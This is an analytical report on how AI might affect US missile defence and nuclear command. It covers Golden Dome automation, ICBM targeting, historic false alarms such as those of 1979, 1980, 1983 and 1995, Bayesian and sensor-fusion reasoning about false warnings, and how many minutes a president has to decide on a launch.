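The Pentagon plans far more automation for Golden Dome, a missile-defence programme that would connect sensors and weapons on the ground and in space to shoot down missiles heading for the United States. A mistake could waste interceptors or destroy a harmless rocket, possibly with grave consequences, but the system would not launch ICBMs.

The argument for automation is that there is little time to shoot down a missile. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that a weapon in orbit might have 90 seconds to see, target and shoot a missile, according to Pirate Wires. That is plausible for an attack on an ICBM during its boost phase, which is short. Part of the phase passes before satellites see the plume, and the interceptor needs more of it to reach the missile. Michael suggested that AI could distinguish a warhead from a decoy or the missile's body and choose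 which weapon to fire.

Machine learning is probably more useful for recognising objects than for choosing weapons. If ten interceptors can each reach any of ten missiles, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them. Standard mathematical methods can find the best pairing in a fraction of a second, given an estimate of each interceptor's chance of hitting each missile. Those estimates are harder to produce, because they depend on knowing which objects are real missiles and how they will move. If an object were labelled wrongly, even a perfect calculation would send interceptors to the wrong places.

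In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said that its command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but object that Guetlein did not say who would decide that the threat had accelerated. They also ask what would happen if an adversary learned what triggers the change. Such an adversary could try to provoke automatic firing, perhaps to exhaust the interceptors before a real attack.

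Gopalaswamy and Dant want officials to write the rules in advance and rehearse them. They point to Israel, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds because officials have tested the rules against thousands of real launches. The comparison is limited because a false siren sends people to shelters for a few minutes, whereas a false interception could destroy another country's satellite launch. Golden Dome's operators would also have no experience of real ICBM attacks.

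The command system is still under development, and nine companies are helping to guide that work. By late August 2026 the programme had held two large tests of software and new connections between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). One took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Further tests depended on money for fiscal 2027 that Congress had not yet approved.

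Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors, but has "not yet bought the decision", meaning the rules that connect the two and the models and tests needed to check those rules. They write from inside the defence industry and want the government to hire an independent integrator, so some of their readers would profit from filling the gap. But tests that send a track from a satellite to an interceptor don't refute their argument, because they show only that the connection works. Officials still have to decide when software may use it to fire.

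The programme's leaders expect AI to speed up these decisions, as Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports. The command system could also spread to American forces overseas, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*. Automated missile defence might then operate much closer to Russia and China.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic suggests officials also see a role for language models. Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military could use Claude to help stop missiles heading for the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract language allowed missile defence.

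Press accounts differ on when the exchange happened and what kind of missile Michael asked about. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates it to early December 2025 and describes hypersonic missiles, while The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a January meeting about an ICBM. In both accounts, the question was about shooting missiles down, not launching them. Michael linked the company's wider dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons to a debate about Golden Dome, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. It is unclear what a language model would do during an interception, since most of the work is tracking objects and steering weapons.

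### How a Minuteman III gets its target

AI can influence a Minuteman III's destination only before launch, because the missile doesn't search for its target or receive new instructions in flight. Its instruments measure its acceleration, and its computer uses those measurements to work out its position and speed.

To set a target, planners turn its coordinates into numbers for the missile's computer. These numbers determine the direction of flight, the velocity the missile needs when its engines stop and the height at which the warhead explodes. The calculation must allow for the Earth's rotation, which carries a target at 55 degrees north about 480 kilometres east during a 30-minute flight. Conventional software has done such calculations for decades.

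Crews once had to visit a silo to load new targeting data, which usually took hours. In the 1970s the Air Force installed the Command Data Buffer, which let crews send the data from an underground launch centre. In the 1990s a new console, Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting, combined targeting and launch controls and made retargeting faster. A missile can also store several targets, so a crew can switch between them without loading new data. Under a 1994 agreement with Russia, the missiles normally point at the open ocean, but a crew can restore a wartime target within minutes.

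Two officers in each launch centre are responsible for ten missiles. After the president decides to launch, software at a command centre can quickly compose an authenticated order. The officers check the order's codes against their own, set the missiles to the plan it specifies and turn their keys. A second crew in another launch centre normally has to do the same before a missile will launch. The crews do not choose the targets, and officials have described no AI that would take over their work.

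AI might help the president's order reach the nuclear forces. Neuman proposed software that would find the fastest and most secure route when some links were compromised. Conventional software can already compare routes if it has data on the condition of each link. Suppose one route uses three links, each with a 99 per cent chance of working, and another uses a single link with a 90 per cent chance. The longer route is more reliable, because the chance that all three links work is about 97 per cent (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99) if they fail independently. During an attack, nobody would know these percentages reliably. AI could estimate them from signs of jamming or intrusion, but it would have little data from nuclear war to learn from.

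The Air Force plans to replace the Minuteman III, mainly because of its age, with a new missile, Sentinel, which is not due to enter service before the 2030s. *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026) reports that spare parts are hard to find and that 410 ageing problems could affect the Minuteman III's availability, although 98 per cent of the missiles are still fit for their mission.

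Sentinel also comes with new launch centres and a modern communications network, and the Air Force has designed it so that engineers can replace parts and software more easily. These changes should make it easier to send the missiles new targeting data, and engineers could later connect AI planning tools with less rebuilding. The modern network may also give hackers more ways in than the old equipment. None of these upgrades requires AI, and adding it wouldn't change the missile's flight.

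### What adaptive targeting would add

Retargeting the missile is already quick, so AI would mainly be used in deciding what it should hit. Adaptive targeting means continually revising targets and strike options as new intelligence arrives. Saltini and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which satellites and other sensors update a database of possible targets. Software ranks the targets by the threat they pose, their importance and their current position, and may suggest which weapon to use. Officers review the changes, and the network sends the approved ones to the forces. After a strike, the software revises the list again using sensor data on the effects.

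Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help with the ranking and perhaps to prepare the technical details of a strike for officers to approve. They say similar methods are already used with conventional weapons in Ukraine and Israel. American commanders want the same speed. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool built from AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. Nuclear planners could borrow from these systems, but there is no public evidence that an ICBM has been assigned a target that AI selected.

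Enemy silos are the clearest example of what ICBM planners could gain. Once a silo has fired its missile, there is little reason to target it. If satellites could identify the empty silos, software could remove them from the target list and assign the warheads to others. Identifying them is difficult because a satellite may not see the plume until the missile is ten kilometres up, so software has to calculate backwards to find the launch point. Silos in China's new fields are only about three kilometres apart, so a small error could make the software remove a loaded silo and keep an empty one.

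Mobile launchers are even harder to hit, because a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away by the time an ICBM arrived. Faster software shortens planning but not the missile's flight time, so for ICBMs, adaptive targeting would mostly change which fixed sites planners choose to attack.

Because the software continually revises its ranking of options, the ranking could change a minute after the president approves one. If the new ranking automatically altered the orders, the crews would receive a different set of targets from the one the president had approved. To prevent this, planners would have to freeze the list before presenting it, and then decide how much new intelligence would justify asking the president again.

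## Would AI make false warnings of attack rarer?

AI could probably prevent some false warnings, especially those caused by sunlight or a harmless rocket that looks like a missile attack to a sensor. It would have helped less with the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which began in computers while the satellites and radars were working normally. In three of the four best-known cases, officers found the error by comparing the warning with information from another source. AI could make that comparison less useful if the same software handled both sources.

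### How officers make and check a warning

The most detailed public account of American procedure is Strategic Command Instruction 534-16, a 111-page document from September 2011. The command released a censored copy in 2018 after the Nautilus Institute, a research group, requested it under freedom of information law. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, warns that a newer instruction may have replaced it and that much of the equipment may have changed, but he expects the basic design to be the same.

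The instruction divides warning into three tasks. Detection means picking out an event, such as a launch or nuclear explosion, from background noise such as auroras and solar glare. Discrimination means using the event's location, direction and other features to work out whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means sending the results to command centres, by computer link or by voice. All three can produce mistaken reports. Operators can adjust how often this happens, but according to the instruction the possibility "can never be eliminated".

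Officers therefore spend much of their time dismissing signals. The most complete public figures come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated the warning system after the alarms of 1979 and 1980. At the time, duty officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference" to compare data whenever something unusual appeared. If the threat still looked possible, they called a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior commanders. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four events in that period led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

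No comparable figures are public today. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that receives the satellite data. But recent wars have involved hundreds of launches in a day.

The main safeguard against a mistaken report is dual phenomenology, which means checking satellite warnings against ground radar. It works only where both kinds of sensor cover the area. The instruction rates the coverage of each kind separately, and the top rating, green, requires coverage of only 75 per cent of the threat area. Russia has had much larger gaps in coverage. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) cites a US Congressional Budget Office estimate that Russia's ageing satellites could then observe American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. For the rest of the day, Russian officers had no satellite data to check a radar alarm against.

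American regional commands follow a different rule from the one for attacks on the homeland. A short-range missile can arrive within minutes, so regional commanders want the fastest possible report and accept, in the instruction's words, an "increased likelihood of false event reports". The difference makes sense because a false regional warning usually just sends troops to shelters, while a false strategic warning could reach a president who is considering retaliation.

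However, the two systems are not fully separate, because they use the same infrared satellites and main ground station. Hayes worries that a regional mistake could now spread through the whole network within minutes. A national warning centre provides some protection, because it has to judge whether each regional report is true. In peacetime, a regional operator must also take two separate actions to release a warning message, which prevents accidental releases, but a site commander can reduce this to one action in a crisis or war.

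An AI classifier would need different alarm thresholds for these two jobs. Wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have produced many recordings of short-range missiles, but a classifier trained mainly on these recordings might perform worse on ICBMs, which burn for longer and fly much higher.

### Four false alarms and how officers recognised them

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack got into the live computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. The attack shown on the screens included more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Within a minute, officers at two other command posts noticed that something was wrong, because they received some data directly from the sensors.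 The satellites and radars were working normally and had not detected a launch.

Brown told Carter that officers had judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Other records suggest the situation was more dangerous. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, eight minutes after NORAD's screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. The archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call the president when he learned the alarm was false. By then, fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane had taken off. Brown said nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

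The alarms of 1980 came from a faulty computer chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes what happened on 3 June. A screen at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and ICBMs, showed two incoming missiles, then 200 and later 2,020. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

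Hart and Goldwater found that officers had three reasons to doubt the warning. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD's own screen never showed the false data, because its information arrived by another route. Engineers then installed software to catch the error if it happened again. The software missed it on 6 June, when the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

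The false Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 began with a satellite sensor. The satellite watched American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the long path through the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from clouds. Forden and colleagues believe this failed because of a rare alignment in which the Sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were almost in line. High clouds, above most of the absorbing air, may have reflected sunlight towards the satellite like a mirror. The computer reported one launch, then four more. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it fits a Soviet commission's finding that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

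Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the crew checked the equipment and found no fault. But operators could not see a launch in the picture the satellite sent. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely and that the United States would not begin one with so few missiles. He also knew the system was new and had given false alarms before. Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to *Physics Today*.

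Podvig considers the danger of this incident "somewhat exaggerated". He thinks senior officers would probably have recognised the error without Petrov. Soviet procedure was also a safeguard, because the leadership would at most have sent a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. This is a strong argument about the Soviet Union in 1983, but it is less reassuring about a state that plans to launch before the warheads land.

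The 1995 alarm is different because the rocket was real. On 25 January, a Russian radar near Olenegorsk detected a Black Brant XII, a research rocket launched from Norway to study the upper atmosphere. The Nuclear Museum says Norwegian scientists had launched 607 research rockets before, but this one was much larger, about the size of an American Trident II submarine missile. *The Norwegian Rocket Incident* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) says the height and distance of its flight also resembled a Trident's. Norway had announced the launch, but the message did not reach the radar crew.

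The radar could not show what the rocket was for, but after further tracking the radar crew reported that it was heading away from Russia and out to sea, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering website. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source who knows the system has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day later.

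### What AI could improve

AI can help most with detection. Satellites and radars produce many more signals than people can study closely, and most of them are harmless. Software like the false-track filter that Northrop Grumman was developing could remove some of the harmless signals before an officer sees them, leaving officers more time for the rest.

AI could also compare a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones, which Agahi suggests could help to verify a warning. In 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, operators already compared data from American satellites with the heat signatures of known Soviet missiles. Machine learning could make the comparison more detailed by using the way a plume's brightness, colour and motion change from second to second. Because a missile climbs and accelerates and sunlit cloud does not, software that followed the signals for longer might have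 rejected the 1983 alarm, as the operators on duty did when they looked at the picture.

AI might also have helped in 1995 by finding the missing message. Governments announce rocket launches in notices to ships, aircraft and foreign ministries, often in ordinary text. A language model could collect these notices and alert a radar crew when a new track matches an announced launch. An ordinary database could do this if every government used the same format. Neither would help if nobody sent the notice to the crew's computer. A match would not prove that the launch was harmless, since an attacker could announce a harmless launch as cover.

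Agahi's other proposal is to use AI to spot faulty sensors and unreliable data. A program that had learned how displays normally relate to sensor readings could flag a warning that jumps from two missiles to 200 without any new reading. But the 1980 fault could be fixed without AI. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD added software that checked whether an outgoing message matched the data behind it, and a screen that showed its staff what the other command posts were receiving. It also changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like attack reports. It moved software testing to a separate centre, at a cost of $16 million, to prevent another accident like the one in 1979.

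GAO expected these changes to prevent a repeat of the computer failures. It was less optimistic about errors that start with the sensors. In October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket stage for a missile launched from a submarine. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be on a course that could reach the United States. GAO warned that such errors could recur because no system can cover every exception. Better software could help most with these ambiguous tracks, since it could narrow the range of possible landing points sooner or recognise a rocket stage that was about to fall.

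### Where AI could fail

Because no recordings of a real nuclear attack exist, developers would have to train the software partly on simulations. A large attack would be hard to simulate because hundreds of missile plumes might overlap, explosions might blind some sensors, and the attacker might have damaged others beforehand. The simulation would include only the complications its designers had thought of.

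Human officers have never seen a nuclear attack either, so that alone is not a reason to prefer them. Petrov's advantage was that he could use knowledge unrelated to the satellite, such as what the United States would gain by firing five missiles. A modern language model could reason the same way. But Petrov's reasoning relied on a guess about American plans, and the same guess could be wrong in another case, for example if an attacker fired a few missiles first to disable radars or command centres.

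Software can also fail under natural conditions that its developers did not test. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) lists this weakness, which engineers call brittleness, among the flaws that could lead AI to misidentify a threat. The 1983 alarm shows how this can happen even without machine learning. The Soviet military accepted the satellite system for service in December 1982, so its first autumn equinox in regular use came in September 1983. A test that ran through the winter and spring could have missed the alignment.

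Rare errors take a long time to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that software gives fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 hours, engineers need about 30,000 hours without a false alarm, or nearly three and a half years. Showing fewer than one per 100,000 hours would take 34 years. Engineers can shorten the wait by running the software on old recordings, but recordings from SBIRS satellites in high orbits will not look like data from the new satellites in low orbits, where the background moves past much faster. An important change to the software would also require new tests, since correcting one error can introduce another.

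A program could also make false alarms rarer by raising its alarm threshold, but it would then dismiss more real attacks. Better software can reduce both errors, although this is hard to prove for missiles it has not encountered before. Defense Secretary Harold Brown raised a similar problem in 1980, when he told President Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead officers to ignore a real attack warning. If software hid doubtful signals, officers would have no chance to judge them for themselves.

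The reasons for an AI alert may also be unclear. In 1980, officers could see that the numbers on their screens made no sense. A mistaken classifier might instead report a plausible number of missiles, on plausible courses, with a high confidence score. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, fears that AI will create false confidence in the information leaders receive. Shanahan adds that an error could spread through linked systems and that leaders might not know AI had shaped what they were reading. No public test has measured how often these problems would occur in nuclear warning, so the argument rests on how such software behaves elsewhere.

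### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

Even an accurate sensor can give mostly false alarms if attacks are extremely rare. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. In an invented example, the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million, or a little under 1 per cent a year. A satellite system detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a false alarm in an hour without an attack.

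In a billion hours, there would be about 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

If AI cut the number of false alarms to a tenth, 10,000 would remain alongside the same 990 real ones. This would be a large improvement, but an alarm would still have only a 9 per cent chance of being real.

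Now suppose the military leaves the satellite system as it was and adds a radar that also detects 99 per cent of attacks. The radar has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in any hour, ten times the satellites' rate. If officers treat an attack as confirmed only when both systems report it, and the errors are independent, the 100,000 false alarms fall to 100. Both systems would detect about 980 real attacks, so a confirmed alarm would be 91 per cent likely to be real.

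The benefit would almost disappear if the radar repeated half the satellites' errors. About 50,000 false alarms would then pass both tests, and a confirmed alarm would have only a 2 per cent chance of being real.

| System, with invented figures | Average time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites alone | 14 months | 1 per cent |
| Satellites with a tenth of the false alarms | 11 years | 9 per cent |
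| Satellites and an independent radar | 1,100 years | 91 per cent |
| Satellites and a radar that repeats half of their errors | 2.3 years | 2 per cent |

Requiring both systems to agree lowers the chance of detecting an attack from 99 to 98 per cent. In this example, that drop is small compared with the reduction in false alarms. It would be larger if an attacker could easily disable the radar, because officers would then be waiting for a confirmation that could never arrive.

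The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If the hourly chance of an attack rose to one in 1,000 during a severe crisis, an alarm from the satellites alone would be 91 per cent likely to be real, even though the satellites had not become more accurate. No software can measure that starting probability from sensor data. Leaders who overestimate it out of fear will trust the alarm too much.

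A classifier's confidence score is easy to misunderstand. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of real launches and harmless signals, and it gives a new signal a 99 per cent chance of being a launch. That score is correct only if half of the signals the classifier receives in use are launches. If only one in a million is, the same evidence supports a probability of about one in 10,000. Engineers can correct the score if they know the true proportion, but nobody knows it for nuclear attacks.

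### What happens when software combines the sensors

Fusion software, such as the Pentagon's planned Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, can detect things that no single sensor would report. A faint heat signal and a faint radar echo may each fall below the alarm threshold, but together they may be strong evidence of a missile. This is useful, especially for missile defence.

Fusion software may count the same error twice. In the example above, confirmation by an independent radar multiplies the odds of a real attack by 990, the ratio of its 99 per cent detection rate to its one in 1,000 false-alarm rate. If the radar repeats half of the satellites' errors, its confirmation multiplies the odds by only about two. Software that assumed the errors were independent would still use 990, and would report a 91 per cent chance of attack when the correct figure was 2 per cent.

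Satellites and radars do not naturally make the same mistakes, but software can cause them to. One way is through cueing, in which software uses a satellite's report to aim a radar. If the software also lowers the radar's alarm threshold in that direction, radar noise it would normally ignore may appear to confirm the satellite's error. Developers might also train the programs for both sensors on the same flawed simulation. A faulty update or an intruder trying to fake an attack could also affect both sensors at once.

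Even a small proportion of shared errors can cancel the benefit of better software. Suppose that AI makes the satellites and the radar in the example ten times less likely to give a false alarm. If their errors remained independent, false alarms that passed both tests would become 100 times rarer. But if the radar repeated just 1 per cent of the satellites' remaining errors, such alarms would be about as common as before the upgrade. If it repeated a higher proportion, they would be more common than before, even though both the satellites and the radar had improved.

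Sensor data could still be fused, but the arithmetic is a reason to keep a separate path from each sensor to the officers. One program could process the satellite data and another, trained on different data, could process the radar data. Officers would see both results as well as the combined estimate, which they could not check against the sensors if they saw it alone. Strategic Air Command adopted a simple version of this after the 1980 alarms. It told duty officers to compare NORAD's report, in most conditions, with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bomber crews.

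Hart and Goldwater also recommended that the people who decide whether an attack is under way remain separate from those who direct the response. The same principle could apply to AI. If one language model summarised the warning and also drafted the president's options, an error in the summary would probably reappear in the options, and the agreement between the two would make both look more reliable.

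Developers could test for shared errors before fielding such software. They could feed it recordings in which the satellite data contain a known error and the radar data are normal, and measure how often the radar program reports a missile anyway. They could then repeat the test with errors in the radar data. To pass, the software would need a low rate of false alarms from both sensors together, which matters far more than the rate for each sensor alone. That joint rate would be hard to measure because such errors should be rare, so engineers would have to create many of them deliberately, including some that the software's developers had not seen.

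## How many minutes does a leader have, and does AI add or remove any?

An American president would have about two to ten minutes to decide whether to launch ICBMs before Russian warheads hit them. AI might add a minute or two by speeding up the steps before and after that decision. Analysts disagree about whether the president would get the extra time or whether commanders would come to expect faster answers. AI could make a much larger difference in a country that now plans to retaliate only after an attack. If better warning persuaded its leaders to launch before the warheads landed, they would have minutes to decide instead of hours or days.

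### The 30 minutes after a Russian launch

Bruce Blair, a former ICBM launch officer who later worked on nuclear disarmament at Princeton, published a detailed timeline of the American procedure, in minutes from a Russian launch, in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). The steps and times in the table are Blair's, and the last column is an interpretation of them.

| Minutes after launch | Step | What limits the speed |
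|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | satellites detect the plume | the missile has to climb into view |
| 1 to 4 | warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | analysis and judgement |
| 4 to 9 | staff alert the president and call advisers | reaching people |
| 9 to 10 | the head of Strategic Command briefs the president | the speed of speech |
| 10 to 15 | ground radars detect the missiles and teams confirm the attack | the radar horizon |
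| 10 to 17 | the president deliberates | the deadline for launching |
| 17 to 17.5 | the president gives the order and proves his or her identity with a code | a spoken exchange |
| 18 to 20 | the Pentagon's war room composes and sends the order | checks and transmission |
| 20 to 22 | crews check the order, then target and unlock the missiles | checks by people |
| 22 to 27 | ICBMs leave their silos | a preset firing sequence |
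| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | |

The warheads begin to land after about 27 minutes. The last ICBM leaves its silo ten minutes after the president's decision, so the president has to decide by minute 17. The briefing ends at minute 10, which leaves seven minutes to decide. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the decision. That is close to Blair's timing, although the equipment has changed since.

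Much of the timetable depends on people. The Pentagon's command centre may ask the defence secretary for approval before it alerts the president. Blair notes that senior advisers have sometimes failed to join the call in time, in both exercises and real alarms, and that they speak only if the president asks for their views. The one-minute briefing, about 150 words at an ordinary speaking speed, has to cover the threat, the options, the expected deaths in Russia and a recommendation.

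The president does not need anyone's agreement to order a nuclear launch. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). In the final conference, he would help authenticate the order.

Other estimates of the president's time range from two minutes to ten. Blair had earlier put the limit at ten minutes, according to The Japan Times (2017). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) reports that analysts expect the president to have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, because confirming that the attack is real takes up so much of the missiles' flight time.

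Blair's timeline suggests one reason for the gap. The president starts deliberating at minute 10, but radar confirmation may not arrive until minute 15. A president who waited for it would have two minutes left, close to Lewis's figure. The longer estimates therefore include time when satellite data may be the president's only evidence of an attack.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives a much longer figure, 18 to 28 minutes, but it covers both warning and decision. It is the time left from a 30-minute flight after subtracting the time needed to launch, which is two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine-launched missiles.

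### Less time in a submarine attack

A submarine's missiles may arrive in 15 minutes or less. Suppose one is on a 15-minute flight to Washington and the American procedure takes as long as in Blair's timeline, although officers would presumably try to hurry. The briefing ends at minute 10. Checking the president's identity and sending the order takes another three minutes, so the president has to decide by minute 12, two minutes after the briefing, to get the order out before the explosion. On a 12-minute flight, the deadline would pass a minute before the briefing ended.

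Launching on warning would be harder still if the submarine aimed at the silos. The first ICBM leaves five minutes after the president's decision and the last after ten. If the submarine's missiles took 15 minutes to arrive, the president would have to decide the moment the briefing ended to save any of the ICBMs, and by minute 5 to save them all. On Blair's timings, launching on warning would come too late, although a 1968 history by Strategic Air Command suggested that "fire on warning" was the best military response to submarine attacks on ICBM sites, according to the National Security Archive.

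A combined attack could also shorten the time for responding to ICBMs. If submarine-launched missiles hit Washington at minute 15 and ICBMs reached the silos at minute 30, the first explosion could kill the president while the silos were still intact. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that getting a usable decision from a successor would then be very difficult. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines near the American coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight. Software could not speed up the response if the sensors missed them.

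### How much time could AI save?

AI can do little about the first minute, because satellites can't detect the plume until the missile has climbed high enough. It also can't extend a radar's range over the horizon, although it might confirm an attack from a shorter track. Before the president's decision, the best opportunity to save time is the three minutes that warning teams spend assessing the threat. After the decision, AI would hardly speed up writing the order, which Blair describes as half the length of a tweet, but it might help the order travel faster through damaged networks.

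Some of the remaining delay is deliberate. Hays points out that the designers of the electronic locks on nuclear weapons meant them to slow the process and let people make a final check. Software built for speed could undermine that purpose.

Officials do not appear to have published measurements of how much time AI would save, so the savings in the table below are assumptions. The last column shows how long the president would have with both satellite and radar evidence if radar confirmation came at minute 15.

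| Case | Briefing ends | Decision deadline | Time to decide | Time after radar confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair's timeline | minute 10 | minute 17 | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |
| AI saves 10 seconds on the assessment | minute 9:50 | minute 17 | 7 minutes 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
| AI saves a minute on the assessment | minute 9 | minute 17 | 8 minutes | 2 minutes |
| AI saves a minute on sending the order | minute 10 | minute 18 | 8 minutes | 3 minutes |
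| AI saves a minute on both | minute 9 | minute 18 | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |

Saving a few seconds makes almost no difference. Saving a minute matters more, but how much depends on where AI saves it. If the warning teams finish a minute sooner, the president gets an extra minute, but it comes before the radars have reported. The president can wait a minute longer for evidence that might expose a false alarm if the order travels a minute faster. A minute saved on communications would therefore probably do more to prevent a mistaken launch, although public discussion of AI concentrates on analysing warnings.

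The same minute also matters more when a leader has less time. It adds about 14 per cent to Blair's seven minutes, but 50 per cent to the two minutes in the example of a submarine attack on Washington.

The hours that officials hope to save on preparing new strike options would matter mainly in slower crises.

### Would leaders use the extra time to think?

Supporters of AI in nuclear command argue that algorithms could process intelligence about a possible strike more quickly and so give the president more time to decide (Breaking Defense, 2025). Hays expects that clearer warning data could allow a longer conference with more people. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks the added time could also help leaders de-escalate.

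The argument that AI could give a president more time to decide has some merit. If the analysis finishes sooner and nothing else changes, the president could use the minutes saved.

But commanders also want speed for its own sake. In testimony that Hays quotes, General Cotton said that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". That could mean faster staff work followed by longer deliberation, or it could mean a quicker decision. The use of AI in nuclear command was still contentious in January 2025, when the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, held a debate, *PONI Live Debate*, on whether the United States should rely more on it.

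How AI affects decision time may depend on ordinary rules such as reporting deadlines. In Blair's timeline, warning teams have to state their confidence by minute 4. Suppose new software gives an assessment at minute 2. If the deadline stays at minute 4, officers gain two minutes to check the software against other evidence. If commanders move the deadline to minute 2, the president hears sooner but the officers have no time to check. Messmer worries about the second outcome because operators may lack both the time and the information to challenge a neural network whose reasoning they cannot follow. The president might then spend the two extra minutes considering a false alarm that officers would otherwise have caught.

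Extra information takes time to absorb, too. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. If software saved a minute but added 300 words to the briefing, reading them aloud would take two minutes, leaving the president a minute less to decide. Limiting the briefing's length would be a simple remedy, but someone would have to decide what to leave out.

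Conventional wars provide some evidence of how armed forces use faster analysis. Messmer cites reports that the operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies targets, did not have enough time to verify its recommendations. Agahi says AI greatly reduced the time American forces needed for targeting in the 2026 war against Iran, and cites the strike on a school in Minab as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking them. It is unclear how much AI contributed to that strike.

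These cases support the critics, but the pressure to fill saved time with more work is weaker in nuclear warning. An air campaign usually has more possible targets than staff can examine, so commanders can use any time they save to attack more of them. A missile warning team has one question to answer, and answering it sooner doesn't produce another attack to assess.

Critics also expect rivals to match each other's speed. Matching speeds doesn't shorten the warning of an ICBM attack, because software doesn't change a missile's flight time. If both sides could launch sooner after a warning, each might even worry less about losing its silos and feel less need to strike first. The critics' argument is stronger for the period before a launch, when a government that expects its opponent to find targets and decide more quickly may fear losing its missiles if it waits another hour.

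### The human timetable and machine control

In the Vox article *When it comes to nukes and AI, people are worried about the wrong thing*, Keating (2025) describes the two or three minutes that a president might have for a consequential decision as "an absurd amount of time." In July 2026, Keating told Lawfare that even 30 minutes was not a reasonable amount of time for an unprepared person to make such a choice. Much public concern about AI and nuclear weapons is instead about a machine launching them by itself, which the 2025 article describes as far-fetched for now.

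There is a good case for treating the short deadline as a graver problem today than a machine with authority to launch. The deadline already exists, whereas no public evidence shows a government building such a machine. Agreeing that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Presidents Biden and Xi did in November 2024, doesn't give leaders more time to decide.

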